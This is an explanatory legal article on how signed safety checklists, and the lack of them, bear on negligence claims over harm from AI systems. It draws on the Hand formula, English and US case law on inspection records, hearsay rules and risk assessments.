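# Signed safety checklists as evidence in negligence claims over harm from AI systems

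## How negligence is proved and where a checklist fits

A signed safety checklist is a fixed list of safety steps that a named person signs and dates to record that each step took place. Aircraft mechanics, surgical teams and shop managers use such lists. A company that develops AI systems can complete one before it deploys a system, whether to users or within the company. If the system later injures someone, the developer may produce the list to show that it took care, or the injured person may point out that no list exists. How much this helps either side depends mainly on the law of negligence, which allows a person who suffers harm to claim compensation from someone whose carelessness caused it.

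Judges made most of negligence law, and it covers new technologies even before legislatures act. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) regards ordinary negligence as the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that already clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of English lawyers, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special liability regime (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026).

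### What the claimant must prove

The claimant, the person who sues, must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and courts award damages for that kind of harm. Lawyers divide the list slightly differently. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model instruction for juries in that state, lists only three findings, and the judge decides duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the Taskforce's statement, adds that in England the loss must have been sufficiently foreseeable.

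Duty is seldom disputed in American cases. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that modern courts define it very broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. English courts may be less ready to find a duty. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other firms build) is unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It also thinks that a company that builds an application and issues updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty by doing so. A log of those updates could therefore help the claimant show that the company owed a duty, before the court considers whether it was careful.

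Most arguments about checklists concern breach, which means falling below the standard of care, but a claimant must also prove causation and damage. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that patients must prove that the negligent act or omission caused the harm. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the breach, so a developer that skipped a safety test may escape liability if the test would have missed the fault anyway. To illustrate the need for damage, Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. She may get a ticket, but nobody can sue her for negligence. The same applies to a company that releases a system without a checklist and injures no one. Bodily injury and property damage qualify most easily, while courts often reject claims for lost profits or distress alone.

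The claimant has the burden of proving all of this to be more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in the United States. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant loses. A defendant who blames the claimant must prove that the claimant was at fault. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), proving this reduces the damages by the claimant's share of responsibility. There is also an evidential burden, the need to produce enough evidence on a point to avoid losing on it. If a claimant has no evidence of breach, the case may never reach the jury.

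Paperwork matters in proving negligence because the claimant usually knows how the system behaved but little about what the company did before release. Ramakrishnan expects that people injured by egregious behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, will generally find enough evidence of carelessness to get to a jury. But searching for that evidence costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers the settlements they can obtain and may deter some from suing.

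### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

The standard of care is usually that of a reasonable person or firm in the defendant's position. California's instruction, in Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, leaves the jury to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. The test is objective. Choi points out that newly licensed teenagers and professional racing drivers face the same standard on the road, and that an AI engineer could not plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. The engineer would not, however, have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

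The best-known attempt to make this more exact comes from a wartime accident in New York harbour, the subject of the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge *Anna C* broke loose on 4 January 1944 after two men from a tug had readjusted her mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke away. Judge Learned Hand went through a hundred years of decisions on absent bargees, found no general rule, and explained why there could not be one. The owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

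B < P × L

Because barges were constantly moving in the crowded harbour, Hand thought it fair to require a bargee to be aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. This bargee invented one, and Hand treated the fabricated story as positive evidence that he had no real excuse. The same reasoning could apply to a safety record filled in after the event.

Some figures that Ramakrishnan uses to discuss insolvency also illustrate the formula. A developer faces a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe with damages of $200 billion. It can choose a basic safety programme for $10 million, which cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%, or a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%. Each row below compares a programme with the next cheaper option.

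| Programme | Extra cost (B) | Fall in risk | Expected loss avoided (P × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percentage point | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $40 million | 0.5 points | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $150 million | 0.4 points | $800 million |

Every step costs less than the loss it avoids, so reasonable care under the formula means adopting the comprehensive programme. A developer that adopted only the basic programme would be in breach even if it had completed that programme's checklist perfectly.

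Real cases do not have numbers this exact. Hand offered the algebra only as a possible aid, and California's instruction on the standard of care contains none. But weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it is common well outside the United States. CLIC's *Standard of care*, a public legal guide for Hong Kong, describes courts doing this and uses the Hand formula as an illustration. Courts may expect more of a defendant who knows that the claimant is unusually vulnerable.

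The barge case also illustrates causation. If the bargee had been aboard, the tug's men would have ignored any protest he made about the lines, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and the owner recovered the collision damage in full. But the bargee would have found the leak and called for help, and the tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A claimant who relies on an unticked box must likewise show that omitting that step caused the particular harm.

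### Two meanings of due diligence

People often use "due diligence" loosely to mean reasonable care, or the checks that a careful buyer makes. A&O Shearman's summary uses the phrase this way in stating that a professional who adopts a new AI system without proper due diligence is likely to be in breach of duty. The claimant still bears the burden of proving the failure.

In some statutes, due diligence is instead a defence that the defendant must prove. Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* protects a person charged with a food offence who proves that he "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid committing it. Nottinghamshire County Council's guidance explains that the prosecution need not show intention or knowledge for these offences, so without the defence the law could be unfair to a business that had done its best.

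The High Court's decision in *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010) gives an idea of what a defendant relying on due diligence has to prove. Two 15-year-olds working with trading standards officers bought a utility knife from a corner shop, which relied on a due diligence defence in the Criminal Justice Act 1988. The shop had handwritten signs, unrecorded staff training and a "refusals book" for noting sales that staff had turned down. The Crown Court criticised all three but acquitted the shop, saying it was "just persuaded". On appeal, Mr Justice Roderick Evans was not satisfied that the Crown Court had applied the right test. It had apparently started from Lord Diplock's earlier remark that due diligence is "the converse of negligence", and asked whether the company had been negligent and its state of mind reprehensible. The statute requires a business both to take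 all reasonable precautions and to exercise all due diligence to ensure that its staff follow those precautions and that they remain adequate.

So the statutory defence may require more than an absence of carelessness, and the defendant bears the risk if the records are thin. But both defences apply to criminal charges, not to an injured person's claim for compensation. This is easy to forget when a company calls its safety file its due diligence.

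### What a signature can prove

Inspection sheets and similar records often appear in public liability claims. These are claims against a business or public body by members of the public, such as a shopper who slips on a wet floor, rather than by its own employees. A signed safety checklist in such a claim might prove that a step was done, that the signer knew of a risk, or that the list itself was adequate. A court can accept one of these and reject the others.

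The most obvious use of a signed checklist is to show that somebody did the step. The signature is one person's assertion, and its value depends on whether the signer did the check herself, when she signed, and how well the other evidence fits. The refusals book in Croydon shows how an incomplete record can fail as proof. One shop assistant thought she refused about one sale a day, but the book held only one entry of hers, and by her own estimate about twenty refusals were missing.

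A checklist can also count against a company by showing that it knew of a risk. If an AI developer's checklist has a line for testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, the company can hardly argue later that it never thought of that danger. Foreseeability of harm bears on both breach and causation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies' acknowledgement of possible misuse will tend to make such misuse foreseeable in the eyes of a court. A dated signature beside a specific risk is presumably stronger evidence than a general public warning. It may also make the precaution look cheap, since the company had already put it on its to-do list. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

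Whether a checklist was adequate depends on what the company should have put on it. A signature cannot settle that, because the signer vouches only for the listed items, and the claimant may be complaining about a missing one. A court would look to expert evidence and industry guidance, but for AI there may be little agreement. Choi observes that attempts to define "reasonable" software development have long failed, and that NIST, the US standards agency, concedes in its AI risk framework that there is a lack of consensus on how to measure risk. He is not wholly pessimistic, because commercial developers are few and use rather similar methods.

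A company may test thoroughly without writing anything down, so the absence of a checklist does not by itself prove that it failed to test. But without one, the company has less evidence to answer the claimant's. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that English courts can draw inferences, or view the claimant's evidence more benevolently, where a defendant's failure to record or keep information contributed to the uncertainty.

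### Four grades of legal weight

How much a document counts is separate from what it tends to prove. It counts least when it is excluded from evidence, which means the jury never sees it and neither side can rely on it. A judge may exclude a document as irrelevant, and a legislature may require exclusion so that people write candidly about risks without fear of helping a later claimant.

Most safety documents count as some evidence, which the jury (or the judge, where there is no jury) weighs with everything else and may reject. Choi would treat compliance with future AI safety standards this way, as persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability, whereas breach of a safety statute can be powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence.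 If a statute required a checklist and the developer had none, a court could give its absence more weight than it would have given the completed checklist.

A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the court must draw the conclusion unless the other side disproves it. California presumes negligence when someone breaks certain safety laws, a rule that Justia's *Negligence*, an index of the state's jury instructions, lists as the presumption of negligence per se. Ramakrishnan quotes a proposal by the torts scholar William Powers that clearly shows how a presumption differs from ordinary evidence. It concerns manufacturers that depart from their own specifications. If the departure raises only a permissive inference, the jury may, but need not, find negligence without proof of what caused the flaw. If it raises a presumption, the manufacturer loses unless it brings evidence of reasonable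 care. Ramakrishnan would give people injured by a clearly malfunctioning AI model at least the permissive inference, and mentions a more aggressive version in which the developer has to prove its care, which would be very hard without records.

The strongest protection is a complete defence, which defeats the claim once the defendant establishes it. This normally requires a statute. A safe harbour is one such rule, and it protects a defendant who has met listed conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may shield developers who comply with regulation, but urge caution. A checklist's effect depends largely on how the statute is drafted. The Food Safety Act defence requires the defendant to have taken precautions and exercised diligence, so a checklist is only evidence towards it. A legislature could instead attach the defence to the checklist itself.

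### Strict product liability

In negligence, a manufacturer pays for harm only if it failed to take due care, but under strict product liability it pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all due care. Proof of care, including a truthful checklist, matters less under strict liability because the dispute is about the product's condition rather than the manufacturer's conduct.

It is unsettled how far strict product liability applies to AI. A&O Shearman reports that the English statute will generally apply only where the AI is part of a physical product, and that the Law Commission plans to review the position of pure software. In the United States, Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Choi writes that most American product liability law now relies on notions of reasonableness, so in many courts it differs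 less from negligence than it does in theory.

Where liability is strict, a company also has less to gain from careful records. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule, a company's lawyers can tell its leadership that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. They can't make that argument under strict liability. In his insolvency example, a developer has assets of $5 billion, so it can lose no more than that, however large the catastrophe. The basic programme saves it an expected $50 million for $10 million. The advanced programme would save it a further $25 million but cost another $40 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would stop at the basic one. Under a negligence rule, it has a reason to adopt the advanced programme, because enough care may free it from liability altogether.

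## Judgments in which the defendant produced a completed checklist

English courts have worked out how much weight to give inspection records mainly in low-value claims about wet floors and potholes. The shop or council usually has some system of checks, and the parties argue about whether the system was good enough and whether staff followed it on the day of the accident.

### Spilt yoghurt and the burden of explaining it

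The leading case is *Ward v Tesco Stores Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1976. May Ward slipped on yoghurt in a Tesco supermarket in Liverpool. *Ward v Tesco Stores revisited* (2023), an article from the barristers' set Deka Chambers, recounts the evidence. Staff brushed the floor five or six times a day, and anyone who found a spillage was supposed to stand by it until a cleaner came. The manager accepted that there were about ten spillages a week. But Tesco could not say when anyone had last cleaned the floor before the accident. Ward also testified that about three weeks later she saw spilt orange juice left on the store's floor for 15 minutes.

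Tesco argued that Ward had to prove that the yoghurt had been on the floor long enough for staff to find it. Injured shoppers can rarely prove this, and Ward could not, but the court held by two to one that she did not have to. Lord Justice Lawton reasoned that such accidents do not ordinarily happen if staff keep floors clean and deal with spillages at once, so Tesco had to give some explanation. He called this burden "evidential, not probative", because Ward still had to prove negligence overall. Lord Justice Megaw added that a shop could escape liability by showing that the accident was at least equally likely to have happened despite a proper system.

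Lord Justice Ormrod dissented, reasoning that a customer might have knocked the pot of yoghurt off the shelf moments before the accident, which no reasonable system would have prevented. He also doubted that better evidence of cleaning would have helped much, because proof that a sweeper had passed five minutes before the accident would not have shown that the system was any better than if the sweeper had passed an hour before. That is a fair point about the system, but nobody knew how long the yoghurt had been on the floor, and a timed entry would have limited how long it could have been there.

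Later courts have mostly applied *Ward* only where spillages are frequent and the business knows it. In *Furness v Midland Bank* (2000), an employee slipped on water on an office staircase where spillages were almost unheard of. The Court of Appeal thought that an instruction to look out for water there would become "merely an incantation". In *Laverton v Kiapasha* (2002), it saw no need to apply *Ward* where customers had walked rainwater into a takeaway. In *Lougheed v On the Beach* (2014), Lord Justice Tomlinson doubted Lawton's reasoning in *Ward* and refused to apply it to wet steps in a Spanish hotel because nobody had shown that water was likely there. A business with a rare hazard may therefore win without producing any record, while one that knows of a recurring hazard has to explain why the accident was not its fault. An AI developer whose own tests repeatedly find the same fault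 would presumably be in the same position as the supermarket in *Ward*.

### Inspection logs and oral evidence in shops and bars

A shop can lose even if it has the kind of record Tesco lacked. In *Seamus Stennett v Dunnes Stores (Bangor) Ltd* (2014), heard by Mr Justice Maguire in the High Court in Northern Ireland, Stennett had slipped on spilt sugar in an aisle in Enniskillen at about 12.35 one day in May 2006. The shop's log recorded that the checkout supervisor had looked for hazards four times an hour. Stennett's barrister pointed out that one inspection was logged between 12.33 and 12.37, when by the supervisor's own account Stennett was telling her about his fall, and said the log and her account could not both be right. He also criticised her method of inspection, which was to stand near the checkouts and look down each aisle, a distance of 20 to 25 yards.

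Maguire found against Dunnes without ruling on the timing. He accepted the criticism of the method, because someone looking from the end of an aisle could easily miss a spill, especially with customers and trolleys in the way. He was also surprised that the shop produced no written procedure for dealing with spills, and he had no evidence of how many staff were working or where. Even if every entry in the log was true, it recorded a check that was unlikely to find sugar on the floor.

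The Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of an airport patrol in *Knight v Rentokil Initial Facilities Services* (2008). A passenger slipped on water near a luggage carousel at Stansted. The airport's duty manager had walked through 15 or 20 minutes earlier and noticed nothing. The trial judge found that the water was already there and that the patrol was not a systematic inspection of the floor. She called the cleaning contractor's system good but thought it needed enough observation to find a spill within five or ten minutes. Lady Justice Arden refused permission to appeal.

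Nicolle Wade sued a Leicester bar after she slipped on a spilt drink at about 12.30 am and broke a bone in her foot. The bar had no log of its floor checks, but the assistant manager testified that a supervisor and two "spotters" continually walked the floor, collecting glasses and looking for spills. Forbes Solicitors' *Slips and trips* (2023) reports that the county court judge believed the assistant manager but still found for Wade. His seven reasons included that nobody who carried out the checks had given evidence and that the bar had not documented where or when they took place.

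The High Court reversed him in February 2023, in *Apres Lounge Ltd v Wade*. Mr Justice Knowles found that staff had monitored the floor continuously and covered every area at least every 10 to 15 minutes. He thought the county court's approach would have meant that no spilt drink could ever be on the floor. According to Estates Gazette, a drink on the floor was enough to require the bar to explain it, but the formal burden of proof stayed with Wade, and the bar's evidence of reasonable care answered her case. The manager's account was direct and detailed enough to make up for the lack of paperwork. By contrast, Temple Garden Chambers' *Bourne Leisure v Shakespeare [2012] QBD* (2024) describes a holiday resort that lost because its inspections were insufficient and it could have improved them without ruining the atmosphere in its nightclub.

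A large retailer also won without a log of every check, after a customer slipped on a clothes hanger in its Burnley store in July 2020. According to its solicitors, Weightmans, the retailer produced risk assessments that identified the hazard, training materials and records, and CCTV showing a generally tidy floor. Three members of staff also testified that someone had checked the area just before the accident. The claimant argued that the shop should have documented all its regular checks. The judge doubted that this was necessary or even practicable in a busy shop, and could not see how a written record of hangers on the floor would help on the issue of risk.

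The retailer's paperwork showed that it had thought about the hazard and trained people to deal with it, and evidence from the staff and cameras showed what happened that day. A company that relies on a signed checklist alone needs the checklist to show both. The log in Stennett's case could at best show what happened on the day.

### Section 58 and systems that were inadequate

Councils responsible for roads have a harder task than shops because section 41 of the *Highways Act 1980* imposes an absolute duty to maintain the highway. A claimant who shows that a dangerous defect injured her will usually succeed unless the council proves a defence under section 58. It must show that it took such care as was reasonably required, in all the circumstances, to make that part of the road safe. This is much like the due diligence defence in food law, except that it answers a civil claim for compensation.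 The court must consider, among other things, the kind of road and traffic, the appropriate standard of maintenance, and whether the council knew or should have known of the danger.

Because of the last words of section 58, an experienced inspector's signature on a form is not enough. A council that relies on having arranged for a competent person to do or supervise the work must also prove that it gave him proper instructions and that he carried them out.

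In *Wilkinson v City of York Council* (2011), the council had kept to its own schedule of yearly inspections, and had last inspected the road ten months before a cyclist hit a pothole an inch and a half deep and a foot across. According to Wendy Mayes, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, the national code of practice suggested an inspection every three months. When the trial judge asked why the council inspected less often, its witness answered "financial and manpower resources". The Court of Appeal held that a shortage of resources did not excuse the council and restored the trial judge's decision for the cyclist. According to road.cc, she received £7,360, and Lord Justice Toulson thought the trial judge was fully entitled to find yearly inspection inadequate for a road that served a broader population. Mayes advises councils that inspect less often than the code suggests to give the court a detailed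 explanation, including any risk assessment behind the decision.

In *Crawley v Barnsley Metropolitan Borough Council* (2017), the council's record showed when it had learned of the danger. At 4.20pm on Friday 27 January 2012, a member of the public telephoned to report deep potholes in a residential street. The call handler logged the message and forwarded it to the highway inspectors. On Saturday evening, a jogger stepped into a pothole and injured his ankle. No inspector read the message until Monday, when one went to look and ordered a repair within 24 hours. According to John Collins, a barrister, the council had inspected the street the previous September and repaired the defects it found.

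Although the staff had done what the system required, two of the three appeal judges rejected the section 58 defence, because outside working hours nobody with the necessary skill assessed a report unless it came from the emergency services. Lord Justice Briggs called this a "built-in flaw" (Law Gazette). Lord Justice Jackson dissented because he considered inspection on the next working day reasonable, and Collins asks whether the majority expected too much of one of the smaller authorities. White (2017), in *Court of Appeal decides*, notes that the council lost because it left reports over the weekend without evaluating how serious they were, and that it did not have to inspect every reported pothole at once.

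Lawyers disagree about whether an inadequate system always defeats the defence. Pennock, who was the cyclist's barrister, argues in *Wilkinson lives on in Crawley* that it does. Suppose that a council should inspect a road monthly but inspects it every three months, and one inspection happens to fall in the month before the accident. In Pennock's view, the council still loses because section 58 requires it to prove that it took reasonable care, even if better care would not have prevented the accident. Briggs took a similar view in *Crawley*.

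But in *Williams v Knowsley Borough Council* (1996), the Court of Appeal let a council rely on one inspection seven weeks before the accident. Deka Chambers' *Highway Inspections* (2023) recounts that the council's policy was to inspect every year, but the previous inspection had been 17 months earlier. The trial court had found that the later inspection was properly done and that the paving stone was not yet defective. These decisions may be compatible. A council with a poor system can apparently win if it proves that the danger arose after a good inspection, but it cannot rely on uncertainty about whether regular inspections would have found the defect, as Lord Justice Diplock had ruled in *Griffiths v Liverpool Corporation* (1966).

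Some hazards also develop too suddenly for routine checks to catch. In *Harrison v Derby City Council* (2008), a woman tripped over a depression in a pavement that the council inspected every six months. The Court of Appeal found for the council, because a cellar beneath the pavement might collapse suddenly and it was not reasonable to require a separate inspection regime for that risk.

### An inspection report contradicted by GPS data

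In April 2020 Demetrios Karpasitis rode his mountain bike onto a grass verge in Hertfordshire to pass a jogger, hit a hole and fractured a vertebra. The council's section 58 defence depended on a report that its contractor's inspector, Jeff Cooke, had completed on a tablet just after 10.16am on 13 February. It listed some medium-priority defects but no hole. Cooke said in a written statement that he had walked the path that day and that this would take around ten minutes. GPS data showed that his vehicle had stopped only once, for three minutes, while driving along the A10 beside the path.

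The trial judge gave the GPS data no weight and accepted that Cooke had made the inspection. In *Demetrios Karpasitis v Hertfordshire County Council* (2025), Lord Justice Bean disagreed, and the other two appeal judges agreed with him. He wrote that courts should usually start with documents made at the time, especially those from an impartial source, and only then consider what witnesses say about them. Cooke's report had the same wording as his report on the same stretch six months earlier. Cooke had also declined to come to court, and his only reason was that he had retired. Bean inferred that no walked inspection had taken place, and without one the council had no defence. Karpasitis won, with a 33% deduction for his own negligence.

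Bean did not need to find that Cooke had lied, because much of Cooke's statement, made more than two years after the accident, described what he would have done rather than what he remembered doing. Part of it even helped Karpasitis. A council employee had testified that Cooke would have classed such a hole as non-urgent, but Cooke wrote that he would have asked for it to be made safe within 24 hours, and Bean believed him on that point.

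The GPS data came from the contractor, and the council's solicitors passed it on because they had a duty to disclose it. A claimant could test an AI developer's signed checklist in much the same way, by comparing it with computer logs, which often record when a safety test ran, for how long and on which version of the model.

### Getting a record into evidence

A party relying on a record must get it into evidence before a court can weigh it. The main obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. A tick on a checklist is such a statement, because the person who made it is asserting that she did the step.

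In England and Wales, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 prevents courts in civil cases from excluding evidence merely because it is hearsay. A party should give notice that it intends to use such evidence, as the council in Karpasitis's case did for Cooke's statement 18 days before the trial. The other side can then ask the court's permission to call the person who made the statement and cross-examine them. Business records need no further proof if an officer of the business signs a certificate that they are its records, but the certificate does not establish that their contents are accurate.

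Parties in England therefore argue mostly about how much weight a checklist deserves. Section 4 of the 1995 Act lists matters for the court to consider, including whether the party could reasonably have called the person who made the statement, whether that person made it at the time of the events, and whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent facts. A company can easily get a checklist into evidence, but the judge may give it little weight.

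American federal courts still exclude hearsay unless an exemption or exception applies. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence provides an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event it describes. The company must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A records custodian or another qualified witness can establish this in person or by certificate. The judge may still exclude the record if the opponent shows that the source of the information, or the way the company prepared the record, indicates that it is untrustworthy.

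These conditions matter mainly when a developer offers its own checklist as evidence. If the claimant offers it against the developer, it will usually count as an opposing party's statement, which is not hearsay under the federal rules, so the claimant can use it more easily.

*Palmer v. Hoffman*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1943, limits what a company can call a business record. The case concerned an accident at a railway crossing in Massachusetts in December 1940. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway superintendent and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement under the federal business records law then in force. The Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude it, even if the railway took such statements routinely. Justice Douglas wrote that the primary use of accident reports was "in litigating,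 not in railroading", unlike payrolls and bills of lading, which a business needs for its own operations.

A checklist that engineers complete before release, and that managers use to decide whether to go ahead, seems closer to a payroll. A form that lawyers ask staff to sign after the first complaint is much closer to the engineer's statement. It is less clear how a court would treat a checklist completed before release mainly for use as evidence. It helps the company that nobody had been harmed when the employee signed, but a claimant could argue that the list plays no real part in the business. The company would have a good answer if it had once postponed a release because an item was incomplete.

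### Features that gave records weight

Judges gave more weight to records made at the time, and a recent check was especially useful. In *Does your business have a suitable system of floor inspections?*, Opacic (2023), of Forbes Solicitors, describes a customer who slipped on fence paint in a B&Q store at about 11.15am. The store won after showing that staff had checked the aisle at 11am. Opacic found that in the reported wins by businesses with longer intervals between checks, the last check had usually taken place around 15 minutes before the accident. None of the decisions directly supported a defence based on an inspection hours earlier, though she suggests this may partly reflect which cases defendants choose to fight. Road defects usually develop more slowly, which helps explain why seven weeks was recent enough in *Williams*.

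The person giving the evidence also needs to know what happened. In *Dawkins v Carnival* (2011), a cruise passenger slipped on water in a busy restaurant, and the restaurant manager described the inspection system. None of the many staff said to have been on duty gave evidence. The Court of Appeal would not infer from the system alone that the water had been there for only a few seconds. In *Hassan v Gill* (2012), a greengrocer and his son described how staff swept the shop floor. The greengrocer lost because neither of them had worked on the day of the accident and there were no written records or statements from those who had. A manager who signs a checklist for other people's work has the same problem, unless those people testify or leave records of their own.

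Specific entries are more convincing than general ones. Deka Chambers advises councils that inspection records are particularly useful if they show that the inspector identified equivalent defects elsewhere. A note of a broken slab further down the street, for example, shows that the inspector was looking at the pavement. A checklist with every box ticked does not show this, and Cooke's repeated wording made his report look worse.

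A record should also agree with the testimony and the other documents, although a small mismatch need not discredit it. The overlap of a few minutes in Stennett's case might have arisen because someone wrote down the wrong time, and Maguire did not need to decide whether it had. When a record is missing, the defendant depends even more on its witnesses.

Finally, the record has to describe a step that was adequate for the hazard. In *Hassan*, a claim over grapes, Lord Justice Lloyd said that the law does not require every shop to have a system of walking inspections. What is reasonable depends on the premises, the goods, the staff and the customers. In the same case, Sir Stephen Sedley thought that sweeping roughly every two hours was less likely to be adequate than a well-run system of responding to spills. Asda successfully defended another claim over grapes on the floor by showing that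 staff cleaned up as they went and that a cleaner inspected the aisle every 30 minutes. Evans and Milne report in *Highways and inspection systems* that a county court accepted Kirklees Council's yearly road inspections in 2018, although York had lost with the same interval on a different road.

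## Judgments in which the record was missing

A safety record can be missing because nobody had to make one, because the company failed to make one the law required, or because someone lost or destroyed it. Sometimes the record exists but has a blank entry. Courts treat these four situations differently, but the claimant nearly always has to connect the gap to the injury.

### No rule required a written record

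Cheryl Seppings, a barmaid at the New Inn in Roughton, Norfolk, slipped in a tiled hallway on 3 July 2021 and injured her left wrist. The pub had no written risk assessments, cleaning logs, inspection logs or training records. Employers must assess risks to their staff, but no regulation required a pub to log its floor checks. Seppings argued that the lack of any such system showed that the pub had not taken reasonable care.

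In *Cheryl Sandra Seppings v Crampsie & Son Ltd t/a The New Inn* (2026), the publican's statement had one paragraph on safety, which mentioned a mop, a bucket and a wet floor sign, and he could not produce the staff roster for the day. Master Armstrong thought that a documented cleaning and inspection policy would have been cheap and quick for such a small place, and that telling staff to "clean as you go" was not enough. This is stricter than the High Court's decision in *Apres Lounge*, which was in favour of a Leicester bar that also had no log but whose manager described continuous checks in detail.

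Seppings still lost. She had not seen anything on the floor before or after her fall, and said in cross-examination that she didn't know if anything had been there. The publican testified that he had inspected the spot straight away and found it dry, and Armstrong believed him. Logs and training would not have prevented a fall on a clean, dry floor. In *Ward v Tesco*, by contrast, there was no doubt that yoghurt had been spilt on the floor.

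In *Court rejects assumption-based slip claim*, the defence solicitors Weightmans suggest citing the case against claimants who argue that missing inspection records automatically justify adverse inferences. They also warn insurers that good records still help witnesses remember and may defeat claims earlier. Their remark that an undocumented system "does not automatically prove negligence" should be read with some care, because the court in Armstrong did find a breach of duty. Someone who blames a chatbot for an injury would similarly have to prove what the chatbot said before the developer's missing checklist could matter.

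For routine tasks, a court may not expect an assessment. Judge Siddique (2026), in *Dean Ward & Anor v BCA Automotive Ltd*, quoted Lady Justice Hale's call for "an element of realism" in *Koonjul v Thameslink Healthcare Services* (2000). *Koonjul* concerned an experienced care worker doing everyday tasks in a small residential home, who had taken a lifting course about ten months earlier. Hale cited official guidance that a full assessment of every lifting task might waste effort.

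In *Cornish Glennroy Blair-Ford v CRS Adventures Ltd* (2012), a teacher on an adventure course threw a wellington boot backwards through his legs, fell on his head and was very severely injured. Mr Justice Globe dismissed his claim. Post Online's *Law report* headlined the case "Risk assessment ruled unnecessary".

### Required risk assessments

Since the early 1990s, regulations based on EU law have required British employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of risks to their staff. *Allison v London Underground* (2008) shows how an employer's failure to do so can help a claimant. Ms Allison drove Tube trains and developed tenosynovitis, an inflammation around the tendons, from prolonged use of the handle that controls traction and braking. Personnel Today describes her as a small woman with short arms and small hands, who had already strained her shoulder using the handle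 on another line.

The county court dismissed her claim, but the Court of Appeal allowed her appeal. The regulations required adequate training, and whether training was adequate depended on the risks London Underground ought to have known about. Lady Justice Smith reasoned that an employer ought to have known whatever a suitable and sufficient risk assessment would have revealed. An employer therefore could not rely on ignorance caused by its own failure to investigate. Thompsons, Allison's solicitors, quote the judge's view that risk assessments "should be a blueprint for action". According to Litigation Letter's *Statutory duty to employee is higher than at common law*, this statutory duty went further than ordinary negligence, which covered only risks the employer knew about.

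The UK Supreme Court narrowed that difference in *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (Lords Hodge and Reed, 2016). Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, slipped on an icy footpath in December 2010 on her way to a terminally ill client, and injured her wrist. Her employer knew that an average of four carers a year had reported such falls since 2005, and there were 16 in 2010. A 2005 assessment had nevertheless rated harm from slipping in bad weather "highly unlikely" and the risk "tolerable". The July 2010 assessment did not expressly mention bad weather. Neither assessment considered non-slip attachments for shoes, although these were cheap, and Royal Mail and several councils provided them.

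The trial judge found for Kennedy, a Scottish appeal court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court restored it. Lords Hodge and Reed held that an employer can be negligent for failing to look for risks that are not obvious. A court should consider what a proper assessment would have revealed before it asks whether the precautions were adequate. An AI developer might face the same argument if it completed a checklist that omitted a type of harm its users had already reported.

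Kennedy won her damages under the regulations on protective equipment rather than for negligence. Under those regulations, equipment was suitable only if it prevented or adequately controlled the risk so far as practicable, so the court could infer that the lack of it had contributed to her fall. The judges found causation "more problematical" without that definition, because the trial judge had never decided whether attachments would probably have kept her upright. One expert had said that they would have reduced the risk of a fall and might have eliminated it.

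Since section 69 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 took effect in October 2013, employees have generally been unable to sue for breach of safety regulations alone. Law Society of Scotland's *Court sets out place of health and safety duties* (2016) explains that the regulations still inform the duty of care in negligence. Claimants can still win over an inadequate risk assessment. Inner Temple Library's *Inadequate risk assessment leads to liability being established* (2018) notes that the High Court found an employer liable on that basis in *Chisholm v D & R Hankins*.

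Lady Justice Smith set out the test for causation in *Uren v Corporate Leisure* (2011). Robert Uren was seriously injured when he dived head first into an inflatable pool during a relay race at an RAF fun day in July 2006. Law Gazette's *Armed forces* puts the water's depth at about 18 inches. The trial judge dismissed Uren's claim, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly explained why he preferred the defence expert.

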